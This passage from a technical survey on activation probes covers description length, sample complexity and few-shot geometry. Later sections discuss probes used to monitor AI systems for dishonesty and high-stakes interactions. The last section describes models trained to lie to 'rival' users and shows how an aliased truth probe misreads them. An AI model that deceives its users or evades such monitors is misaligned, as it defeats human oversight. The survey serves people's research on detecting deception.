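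The online code can also be divided into a part for the labels and a part for the probe. The label part is the final probe's total loss on all the labels, after training on all of them, and the probe part is the rest of the code. If Model C's final probe has a loss of 0.1 bits on each of the 16 labels, the labels take 1.6 bits and the probe takes 3.0. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this kind of division to define a simple model as one that needs few samples to learn.

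This interpretation was informal until Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They showed that the number of bits assigned to the model is, on average, at least the number needed to describe its trained weights to someone who knows the training procedure and the inputs. The proof requires the model to fit its training labels closely, but without memorising them so thoroughly that they can be recovered from the weights. In tests on image classifiers, three networks were assigned a negative number of bits, which is impossible for a description length, and all three fitted their training data very badly. Many probes, including Model D's, also fit their labels loosely, so the proof may not apply to them.

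The number of bits attributed to the probe has to be read together with the loss the probe reaches, because the number is also low when there is nothing to learn. Model E's labels take 16 bits to encode with the final probe and 16 bits with the online code, so its probe accounts for zero bits, because there was nothing to learn.

### What the codes showed about ELMo

Voita and Titov tested their codes on the tagging task that Hewitt and Liang had used for ELMo. The experiment is the best-known case in which description length and accuracy lead to different conclusions. Layer 0 of ELMo is the word's basic vector, which doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence.

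| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, control tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. Layer 0 identifies the word, and a random tag depends only on the word. A real tag can also depend on the sentence ("walk" may be a noun or a verb), which layer 0 leaves out. The 950,000 labels were enough for the probe to memorise the random tags, but it needed many of them to do so, and the code for the random tags was 75% longer than the code for the real ones.

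Layer 0 allows better final predictions of the control tags, and accuracy measures this correctly, but it doesn't measure how many labels the probe needed to make those predictions. Voita and Titov therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that description length is correct here and accuracy is not.

They repeated the experiment with ten kinds of probe, each with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control tags for all but the two narrowest probes, which had 50 units per layer. The code for the real tags was shorter with all ten. Its length stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits, while the code for the control tags ranged from 275 to 438, so the size of the gap depended heavily on the probe. None of the ten probes was linear, so the experiment doesn't test whether the result would hold for a linear probe.

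Description length was also less sensitive to chance than accuracy was. When they trained the default probe from different random starting points, sometimes layer 1 had the higher accuracy and sometimes layer 2 did, but the two layers' description lengths stayed well separated.

The variational and online codes gave similar results. For the real tags, the variational codes for the three layers were 163, 85 and 103 kilobits, close to the online codes in the table. Voita and Titov found this surprising, because earlier work on images had found variational codes to be much longer than online ones. They suggest that the earlier result may have been due to the particular variational method used.

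### Trained and random networks

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept its word vectors but had random weights in the layers above them. They used seven tasks, and the table gives the first-layer results for four.

| Task | Accuracy, trained (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Online code, trained (kilobits) | Online code, random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical tags | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
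| Types of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical relations | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 |
| Who did what to whom | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 |

On grammatical tags, the probe on the random network is only two points less accurate than the probe on the trained network, but its code is 53% longer. Voita and Titov present this as an advantage of description length. However, the error rate also nearly doubles, from 2.2% on the trained network to 4.3% on the random one. In most of the seven tasks, the error rate grew by at least as large a factor as the code length did. Small differences between high accuracies can look unimportant when they aren't, and reporting error rates would fix much of that without any codes.

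Other evidence also suggests that the two kinds of measure often agree. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) used only ordinary probes to compare models, citing experiments on models trained on different amounts of text, where ordinary probes had shown the same trends as description length. The strongest case for description length is therefore the layer 0 result, where accuracy and description length put the real and random tags in opposite orders.

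### The ranking can depend on the size of the dataset

Whitney and colleagues pointed out that the older measures can all be read from one learning curve. Let L(n) be a probe's expected loss on new examples after training on n examples. Testing a trained probe gives L(n), or the corresponding accuracy, at a single n. Mutual information corresponds to the loss with unlimited data. Description length is the area under the curve up to n.

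Only mutual information doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Description length keeps growing as long as the probe makes any errors. If Alice sends another 16 labels and the losses stay at 0.1 and 0.4, Model C's description length grows from 4.6 to 6.2 bits and Model D's from 10.8 to 17.2, although neither probe has learned anything more. If two learning curves cross, collecting more data can reverse the ranking.

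Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with a parity problem. Each example is a list of d random bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed, secret subset of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. One representation is the raw list of bits, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong with a fixed probability below one half.

A probe given a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time can be right 90% of the time almost immediately but can never do better, so Alice needs about 0.47 bits per label however many she sends. With the raw list of 100 bits, each labelled example gives one equation about the secret subset. A probe that solves the equations predicts at chance until it has about 100 independent ones, and is then always right. Alice therefore needs about 100 bits in total to send the labels, which is also the number of bits needed to describe the secret subset.

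The noisy copy has the shorter code after 100 labels (47 bits against about 100 for the raw bits) but a much longer one after 1,000 labels (470 bits against 100). The two codes are equal in length at about 213 labels. Between roughly 100 and 213 labels, the raw bits already allow perfect predictions but still have the longer code, which is another example of the catch-up phenomenon.

The same reversal occurs in ELMo. Whitney and colleagues computed description lengths for the tagging task on a small and a large set of examples. They used natural logarithms, so the lengths are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

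| ELMo layer | Loss after 461 examples | Description length, 461 examples | Loss after 474,838 examples | Description length, 474,838 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 has the shortest description length with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838, where layer 1 has the shortest by a wide margin. Researchers using the two dataset sizes would therefore choose different layers, even with correct calculations.

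On the large dataset, the description length may also depend little on how quickly the probe learns. If a probe on layer 0 had its final loss of 0.17 nats from the first label, it would still need about 81,000 nats for the whole dataset, nearly nine-tenths of its actual description length. Subtracting the final loss for every label would give a better measure of how few examples are enough.

### Measuring the cost of reaching a target

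Whitney and colleagues proposed fixing a target loss, ε (epsilon), and asking what it costs to reach it. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above the target:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε)

The sum runs over training sets of every size, without an upper limit. On the plot, it is the area below the learning curve and above a horizontal line at ε. If the loss never rises as the number of examples grows, extra data doesn't change the sum once the curve has reached the line.

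Epsilon sample complexity is simpler:

εSC(ε) = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

This is the closest formal version of "how few examples does a probe need?" It also works with other measures of success. For example, a researcher could ask how many examples a probe needs to reach 95% accuracy.

The next table shows both measures for the 16 film reviews. With a target of 0.4 bits, Model C's surplus is 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.4 bits. Only the first two blocks contribute, because its loss is below the target by the third.

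| Measure | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus description length, target 0.4 (bits) | 1.4 | 4.4 | at least 9.6 |
| Epsilon sample complexity, target 0.4 (examples) | 4 | 8 | more than 8 |
| Surplus description length, target 0.2 (bits) | 2.2 | at least 7.6 | at least 12.8 |
| Epsilon sample complexity, target 0.2 (examples) | 4 | more than 8 | more than 8 |

Some entries are only lower bounds because the probe hasn't reached the target with the labels available. The largest training set in the example has 8 labels, since the last 8 are used only for testing. Being able to report a lower bound is a practical advantage over description length, which always produces a ranking, even if every probe is still useless. In the ELMo experiment, Whitney and colleagues set a target of 0.1 nats. With 461 examples, both measures gave only lower bounds for all three layers, a sign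 that the dataset is too small for this target.

With the large dataset, the probe on layer 1 reached the target at 237,967 examples, with a surplus of 2,765 nats. The probe on layer 2 reached it at 474,838 examples, with a surplus of 7,070 nats. The probe on layer 0 never reached it. These example counts are approximate because each is the smallest tested size at which the probe reached the target.

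An experiment on handwritten digits shows how the target loss can matter even with a lot of data. After 31,936 examples, a probe on the raw pixels had a lower loss than a probe on a compressed version of the images (0.10 against 0.13 nats), but a slightly longer description length (5,002 against 4,898 nats). The probe on raw pixels had just reached a target loss of 0.1, and the probe on compressed images had not.

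These measures need only modest computation, because only the probe has to be retrained for each dataset size. The digit experiments took about a minute to produce one sample of a learning curve at 20 sizes, and the ELMo experiment took about an hour on one graphics processor. Whitney and colleagues repeated the training with several random samples of the data, since a single sequence of labels can be unusually easy or hard to learn from.

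### What the researcher still has to choose

Fixing a target makes the result independent of dataset size, but someone has to choose the target. In the parity puzzle, with a target of 0.5 bits, the noisy copy looks ideal because it has almost no surplus, while the raw bits have a surplus of about 50. With a target of 0.1 bits, the raw bits have a surplus of about 90 and the noisy copy's surplus is infinite, because its loss never falls that low.

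The choice of target can also reverse the ranking of ELMo's layers. Layers 0 and 1 both reach a loss of about 0.75 nats with 461 examples, and layer 0 has the smaller area under its curve up to that point. A target of 0.75 would therefore favour layer 0, whereas the target of 0.1 favours layer 1. The ranking now depends on how strict the target is instead of how large the dataset is. This is still an improvement, because a target specifies what the probe should achieve, while the size of a dataset often depends only on how many labels somebody could afford.

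Whitney and colleagues suggest two ways to set the target. For a practical system, it should come from the design. If an object detector is good enough at 80% accuracy, then the best representation is the one that gets there with the fewest labels. For research benchmarks, they recommend training a large model on the raw inputs with all the available data and using its loss as the target. This guarantees that the target is achievable in principle. But it may also be very strict, and a measure of how many examples it takes to match a large model trained on everything is of little use to someone who wants to know what 20 examples can reveal. (Donoway and colleagues' excess description length replaces the chosen target with the final model's own loss on new examples.)

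Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher must also choose the probe and its training procedure. The parity puzzle depends on a probe that solves equations. An ordinary neural network, which learns by many small adjustments to its weights, is notoriously bad at parity and might need vastly more than 100 examples, so the same raw bits would have a far higher measured sample complexity. Whitney and colleagues suggest that future work could combine several training procedures, for example by switching to whichever one predicts best at each stage. Until then, two sample complexities can be compared only if they use the same probe, training procedure and target.

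### How researchers use these measures now

Description length is now an established tool, though often a secondary one. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues built *Holmes*, a benchmark of 208 datasets that tests what language models encode about English, from word endings to the structure of an argument. They tested 59 models with linear probes on the last layer. For each dataset they report a compression ratio, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels uncompressed divided by their description length. The average ratio was 1.9.

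Waldis and colleagues used compression, alongside selectivity, to check the ordinary scores. Datasets with higher scores tended to have higher compression, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They took this as evidence that the ordinary scores are reliable, and ranked the models by those scores. The ranking therefore reflects how well a probe does after training on the whole training set, and doesn't directly show which models need the fewest examples.

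Compression ratios also need a suitable baseline. Suppose 90% of the labels in a dataset are "yes". A probe that ignores the activations and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 needs 0.47 bits per label, for a compression ratio of 2.1. Uneven labels can therefore account for part of a ratio. Comparing the description length with that of a code based only on label frequencies would remove this part.

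In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used the online code to study bias. They trained probes on nearly 400,000 short biographies to predict each person's gender from a model's activations, and compared each model with a randomly initialised copy. Gender was easiest to extract from the final layer in every model tested. In some layers shortly before the final one, gender was easier to extract from the random copy than from the trained model, so a result from one layer can be misleading about the others.

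Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then tested methods meant to reduce gender bias. One method replaces gendered words in the training text. Using it from the start of training lowered the compression ratio in the final layer of BERT-large from 23.08 to 11.98, while applying it only after ordinary training lowered the ratio to 20.34. Another method, which randomly switches off more of the network during additional training, raised the ratio in the smaller BERT-base from 23.47 to 24.63. They concluded that changes made after ordinary training do little to remove gender from the activations, even when scores on standard bias tests improve.

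Even the most successful method looks less impressive when the ratios are converted back into bits. Gender has two values in this dataset, so an uncompressed label takes 1 bit. The ratio fell by almost half, from 23.08 to 11.98, which means the average label went from 0.04 bits to 0.08. That is still 92% fewer bits than an uncompressed label, so gender remained very easy to extract.

Two newer papers on explaining models' answers also include description-length probes: *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Both describe the online code much as Voita and Titov did, with a probe that predicts each new label after learning from the earlier ones.

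## What decides how few examples a probe needs?

Epsilon sample complexity gives the number of examples a probe needs to reach a target, but not why it needs that many. Two models can hold the same information equally reliably and still differ a hundredfold in how many labels a probe needs, so a low number is not a reliable sign that a model knows the subject well. A calculation with a very simple probe shows how such a difference can arise.

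### Two clouds of points

Suppose the activation vectors for true statements cluster around the point +m, and those for false statements cluster around −m. Each vector has d entries, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The length |m| measures how far apart the clusters are.

A difference-of-means probe averages the vectors of n true examples, averages those of n false ones, and uses half the difference as its weights w. It classifies a new statement as true if w·x is above zero. With unlimited examples, w would equal m. With n per class,

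w = m + e

where e is the error that remains after averaging. An average of n examples has noise with variance 1/n in each entry. The difference between two such averages has variance 2/n, and halving it divides the variance by four, so each entry of e has variance 1/(2n). The error in one entry may be tiny, but there are d entries, so the squared length of e is about d/(2n). The squared length of w is then about |m|² + d/(2n).

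A new true statement has the vector x = m + z, where z is its own noise. Its average score is about |m|², and z makes the score vary with a standard deviation equal to the length of w. The probe is right when the score is above zero, which gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( |m|² / √(|m|² + d/(2n)) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. False statements give the same result by symmetry. The formula ignores some chance variation in w, so it is least exact when n is very small.

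The table shows the accuracy for |m| = 2.

| Examples per class | 4,096 dimensions (%) | 40 dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.9 | 94.9 |
| 100 | 79.1 | 97.5 |
| 1,000 | 94.8 | 97.7 |
| 10,000 | 97.4 | 97.7 |

Accuracy in both columns approaches that of the best linear probe, Φ(2) or 97.7%, so V-information can't distinguish the two cases. But reaching 95% takes about 1,070 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions and about 10 per class in 40 dimensions.

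For a given target accuracy, the number of examples is proportional to d. It depends even more strongly on the separation, |m|. Increasing |m| from 2 to 3 reduces the number of examples from 1,070 to about 98. Decreasing it to 1.5 lowers the accuracy ceiling to 93.3%, so no number of examples is enough to reach 95%.

A probe that fails with 50 labelled questions, as Armstrong and colleagues' probe usually did, may have had too few examples to find the right direction. With 25 examples per class, 4,096 dimensions and |m| = 2, the formula gives an accuracy of only 67%, although the ceiling is 97.7%.

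### The shape of real activations

Real activations don't form round clouds of equal size. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out a more general theory to explain how a brain could learn a new visual category from one or a few pictures. They treated each category as an ellipsoid of activity patterns, longer in some directions than in others. For a difference-of-means probe with n examples per class, the accuracy on new members of class a is about Φ(SNR), where

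SNR = ½ · (signal + bias/n) / √( 1/(D·n) + overlap_b/n + overlap_a )

The signal is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by the squared radius of class a. The bias is R_b²/R_a² − 1, where R_a and R_b are the radii of the two classes. When class a has the larger radius, the bias is negative and the probe makes more mistakes on a than on b. With one training picture each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, a probe was 87% accurate on one flower and 44% on the other.

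D is the effective dimension, or roughly the number of directions in which the class varies substantially. If R_i is the radius along direction i,

D = (Σ R_i²)² / Σ R_i⁴

Forty equal radii give D = 40, while one radius much larger than the others gives D close to 1. The overlaps measure how much each class varies along the line between the two centres. The last overlap isn't divided by n, so it limits this probe's accuracy however many examples there are. A linear probe that also accounts for how the classes vary can overcome this limit.

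A higher dimension helps in this formula but hurts in the two-cloud calculation because the two hold different things fixed. Sorscher and colleagues measure distances relative to the size of the class, and if that size is fixed, variation across more directions means less variation in each. In the two-cloud calculation, every extra dimension adds another unit of noise, so the clouds grow and the relative signal, 4|m|²/d, shrinks. Kishida, in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, gives the full formula, which includes a term for directions in which both classes vary. For the round clouds, this term is as large as 1/(D·n), and the two terms together produce the d/(2n) derived above.

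Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, an image-recognition network trained on 1,000 categories. They trained probes to distinguish pairs of new categories, such as coatis and numbats. The probes averaged 92.0% accuracy with one picture of each category and 98.6% with five. On raw pixels or an untrained network, accuracy was about 50% to 65%. The activation vectors had 2,048 entries, but their effective dimension was only about 35. The formula predicted the errors closely.

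Different geometries can also produce the same accuracy. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found that differences in few-shot accuracy between visual areas in brain scans came from the distance between the centres, while differences across most layers of artificial networks came from the effective dimension.

### Larger models need fewer labels

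Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how the number of labels a probe needs depends on the size of the language model. They used 20 models from five families and trained each probe on between 32 and a million labels. On many existing safety datasets, probes were either nearly perfect after 32 labels or still improving when the labels ran out, so Wu and Wei built six new datasets from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For instance, a true statement names the military branch a person served in, and its false counterpart names another branch.

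They defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe has an error of 0. For k labels, the learning curves roughly followed

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · h / (k + h)

where the floor is the error with unlimited labels, and h is the number of labels that brings the error halfway from chance to the floor. On true and false facts, h fell from 8,200 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 240 for one with 72 billion. With a million labels, the error was 0.18 for the small model and 0.056 for the large one. The large model's halfway point was therefore also a lower error (0.28 against 0.34), so for a fixed target the gap in labels is even wider.

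Wu and Wei summarised the trend as h = B/√N, where N is the number of parameters in billions and B is a constant. This is only a rough guide, since it implies a 12-fold drop in h between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, while the separate fits show a 34-fold drop. B also ranged from 400 to 3,400 across the five families, so two models of the same size could differ more than eightfold in the labels they need. Even so, laws fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

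Larger models have activation vectors with more dimensions, which by itself would increase the number of labels needed in the two-cloud calculation. Better separation between the clouds, or a more favourable pattern of noise, must outweigh this effect. Wu and Wei did not measure the geometry, so we can't tell from their results which it is.

### The choice of probe

Wu and Wei also compared two probes on the same models. One was a logistic regression (a linear probe trained with log loss) on the last token of a single layer. The other read every layer at every token. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the small probe had 3,584 weights and the large one had 100,352. When they used both to judge facts on a 32-billion-parameter model, the small probe was better until there were about 9,100 labels, after which the large one was better.

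McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found a similar pattern when they trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. A probe that averages over the tokens was the best option when data was scarce. Probes that learn which tokens to emphasise were better overall, but they needed a minimum amount of data. Probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations were about as sample-efficient as a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters and more sample-efficient than a fine-tuned model with 8 billion.

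McKenzie and colleagues also found that 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used were enough to improve it. The probe was also trained on a synthetic dataset written by GPT-4o, so the result took more than 32 labels in total. They acknowledge that GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and that the probes may partly have learned to predict what GPT-4o would label "high-stakes".

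Regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, also affects how many examples a probe needs. With few labels, a strong penalty can keep the probe from fitting accidental patterns in the training set. If the penalty is very strong and the classes are balanced, logistic regression finds nearly the same direction as a difference-of-means probe. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) worked with GPT-4o's activations and got the best results from ordinary linear probes with a penalty a thousand times stronger than their software's default. A probe trained with the default penalty may therefore need more labels for the same model.

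Changing the form of the activations before probing can also reduce the number of labels needed. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector using a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. If one of them already represents the property of interest, a few labels might be enough to find it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 classification datasets, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. For each dataset, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and measured its score on test data. They then repeated this with sparse-autoencoder probes among the options. Adding them did not improve the average score at any training size, nor did it help when the share of positive examples varied from 5% to 95%.

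One possible reason is that picking the right features also requires labelled examples. The autoencoders had between about 16,000 and a million features, and the probes used those that differed most between the two classes in the training set. With few examples, many irrelevant features will differ by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that autoencoder probes might improve with further optimisation, and that even a model's "true" features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

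Tillman and Mossing had more favourable results with sparse autoencoders when they took each feature's highest value across all the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues had also tried this, and it raised the share of datasets on which their autoencoder probes beat ordinary last-token probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes combine tokens too, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

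### Descriptions can replace labels

A probe can also need fewer examples because it gets information about the task from another source. Sorscher and colleagues learned a map between word vectors and image activations from one set of image categories, then used it to build probes for new categories from their names alone. These probes were 93.4% accurate, slightly better than probes trained on one picture of each new category.

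Tillman and Mossing did something similar with a language model. They added a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and then probed the activations at the last token. They tested this "prompted probing" on harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews and whether GPT-4o had answered difficult factual questions correctly. It generally needed fewer labels than the other methods, and its advantage over ordinary probing was largest when labels were scarce.

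Tillman and Mossing also compared the probes with the model's direct answer to the same question. The direct answer was a strong baseline, but all the probing methods could beat it with enough labels, most clearly on the factual questions. Adding 1 to 32 worked examples to the prompt didn't improve the direct answers, and on harassment and violence it tended to make them worse. They say their results probably understate how well direct answers can do, since they put little effort into wording the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering.

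An ordinary probe measures what the model computes while reading the text, whereas a prompted probe measures what the model computes when asked about a specific property. A probe might need 500 labels without the question and 20 with it. Both numbers would be correct, but the second would not show that the model works out the property without being asked.

### When positive examples are rare

Someone monitoring an AI system for dishonesty may have thousands of examples of honest behaviour and only a few confirmed lies. The two-cloud calculation suggests how much the extra honest examples can help. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the noise term d/(2n) becomes

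d/4 · (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

With unlimited negatives, this becomes d/(4n₊), the same as for a balanced training set with twice as many positives. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, 95% accuracy would then need about 535 positives instead of 1,070.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested this situation with language models. They trained probes to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, using 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives, and to detect dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark, using 340 negatives. In MASK, the model first answers a neutral question, which establishes what it believes, and is then pressured to say something else. They compared training on all the negatives with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and used a balanced test set in both cases.

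The table shows how much the five probes with the highest AUROC gain on average from using all the negatives. Recall is the share of positives that a probe correctly flags when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

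Extra negatives therefore helped most when positives were scarcest. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to a different kind of spam. For email probes tested on text messages, using all the negatives with 1 to 10 positives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell.

GPT-4o mini also wrote extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives in this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the best five probes, about as much as doubling the real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance got worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the synthetic emails were very similar, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o mini's style instead of the general features of spam.

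The spam experiment also included Qwen3 models of different sizes. Probes on larger models often needed fewer positives, in line with Wu and Wei's results, but the trend was uneven. On text messages, for example, the model with 1.7 billion parameters did better than the one with 4 billion.

Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misbehaviour. They also probed only one layer of each model. More importantly for measuring latent knowledge, they kept only emails that the model classified correctly when given a few worked examples in its prompt. The spam results therefore show how few labels a probe needs to extract knowledge that prompting can already bring out. The number could be quite different for knowledge that prompting can't bring out.

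### What the examples cover

In the two-cloud calculation, each new example comes from the same cloud as the others. In practice, a property such as "the reply follows the user's instruction" covers many kinds of conversation, and examples of one kind may not help with another. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) studied this problem with probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction-following. The main experiments used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and 10 to 590 synthetic conversations.

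Probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies each needed a median of 22 conversations to make half of their eventual gain, while probes for instruction-following needed 164. But when Checkervarty trained and tested on a single kind of conversation, the median was between 7 and 17 for all three properties, with either synthetic or real examples, so the instruction-following examples weren't much harder to learn from individually.

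The probes differed mainly in how well they transferred from one kind of conversation to another. A high-stakes probe trained on one kind had an AUROC of 0.98 on the others, while an instruction-following probe had 0.80. Checkervarty estimated that differences in transfer explained 79% of the gap between instruction-following and the other two properties with synthetic data, and 66% with real data. These estimates come from only three properties, and for a third of the learning curves the uncertainty in the halfway point spanned more than a factor of ten.

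The results also show a limit of the geometric theory. Checkervarty found no feature of the test activations that predicted the number of examples needed better than knowing which property the probe was for. Sorscher and colleagues could predict errors from geometry because their training and test pictures came from the same categories. When the training examples cover only part of a property, the shape of the test activations isn't enough to predict how many examples a probe needs.

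### Comparing the counts

A comparison of two models therefore needs the same mix of examples, the same class balance and the same use of prompts. Using the same probe and penalty for both may favour one model, since the best settings can differ between them. Researchers could instead tune the probe for each model and report the smallest number of examples they find it needs.

Tuning a probe also takes labelled examples, which published counts often leave out. Checkervarty trained probes on as few as 10 conversations, but used a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations to decide when to stop training. Tyagi and Heimersheim avoided needing extra labels in their main experiments by fixing the settings in advance, because someone with three confirmed examples of misbehaviour can't spare any for validation.

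A low count is stronger evidence that a model has the knowledge than a high count is that it lacks it. Model B's probe may have needed 5,000 labels because the activations were noisy or the probe was badly chosen, but neither problem can explain how Model A's probe succeeded after 20. However, a probe trained on only 20 labels can learn some other property that happens to match them.

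## Does a probe trained on few examples find the property that was meant?

A probe learns which property to track from its labels alone. This creates an identification problem when two properties agree on every training example, because no number of such examples can determine which one the probe will track.

Suppose every statement in the test of Model A has the form "X lies further south than Y". Such a statement is true exactly when the first city is the more southerly one, so the probe may be tracking either the truth of the statement or the position of the first city. Success on new statements of the same form can't show which. The statement "Canberra lies further north than Perth" would help, because it is false even though the first city is the more southerly one. The problem has come up in practice. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, cites earlier work showing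 that classifiers trained to detect lies from activations may fail on negated statements.

### Agreement by chance

Small training sets also produce agreement by accident. Take a yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with the label and is present in half of all statements. It matches one label with probability 1/2 and k labels with probability 2^(−k). If a model's activations contain 4,096 such features, independent of one another, the expected number that match every label is 4,096 / 2^k:

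| Labels | Irrelevant features that match all of them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 128 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.004 |

A probe can give a negative weight to a feature that is wrong every time, making it as useful as one that is right every time, so the real numbers are twice as high. A linear probe can also combine features. With 4,096 entries per vector and only 20 statements, some set of weights will nearly always fit all 20 labels, whatever they are.

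A perfect score on the training labels is therefore no evidence that the probe found the intended property, but accidental matches are easy to detect by testing the probe on new statements. A feature that matched five labels by luck will be right on about half of the new statements. Model A's probe was right on nine out of ten, so luck can't explain its result.

### Agreement built into the examples

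Testing a probe on new statements won't show whether it found the intended property or another one if the two agree because of how the examples were collected or written, since the test set then has the same fault. Often the agreement is only partial. If the two properties agree in 90% of the available examples, a random training set of size k contains no exceptions with probability 0.9^k. That is 59% for five examples, 12% for 20 and 0.5% for 50. A larger set will usually include some exceptions, but the probe may still get most of its accuracy from the wrong property.

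*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows with an example why accuracy can't reveal whether a probe has found the property that was meant. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + 0.5N. The second probe gives at least 1 to every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 to every other review, so both probes have a perfect AUROC. But changing whether a review praises the food changes only the second probe's score.

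Klein tested this by training probes to detect opinions of the service in 2,000 real reviews, where opinions of the food and service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then used pairs of reviews that differed in their opinion of the food but not of the service. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. On Gemma-2-9B, the shift was 25% to 63%. When the two opinions agreed only half the time in the training data, the shift for the most accurate probes on Qwen fell to between 2% and 28%.

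The training data can also contain a correlation that doesn't exist elsewhere. In ordinary product reviews, people write "I" or "my" about equally often whether or not they liked the product. Klein selected training reviews so that first-person wording correlated with negative opinions. The probes for negative opinion then came to depend on that wording more strongly than on words such as "not", which really are more common in negative reviews.

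More examples of the same kind can make the problem worse. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a few examples, compares accuracy on familiar data with accuracy on data where a misleading association no longer holds. In the intermediate layers of one network, the gap was at most 3.2 percentage points with one example per class and 5 to 8 points with five examples per class.

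If a probe could reach the target accuracy using any of several properties, it will tend to learn the easiest one, and the example count will be the number of examples needed to learn that property. So if two models have the same knowledge, the one with the more easily learned shortcut could get the lower count.

### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu studied a case in which the two properties agree completely. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. On each trial the user specifies a new code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, so the letter the model produces doesn't reveal which bit it means.

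With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. Training a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" on ally trials therefore uses identical labels and produces identical probes. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two properties are always opposite, so the same probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

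Jayabahu trained three Gemma-2-9B models with rewards for playing the game, until each lied on every rival trial. Probes trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The true bit could still be extracted, since probes trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 for it in all three models. Treating the first probes as truth probes would therefore wrongly suggest that the models had hidden or lost the truth.

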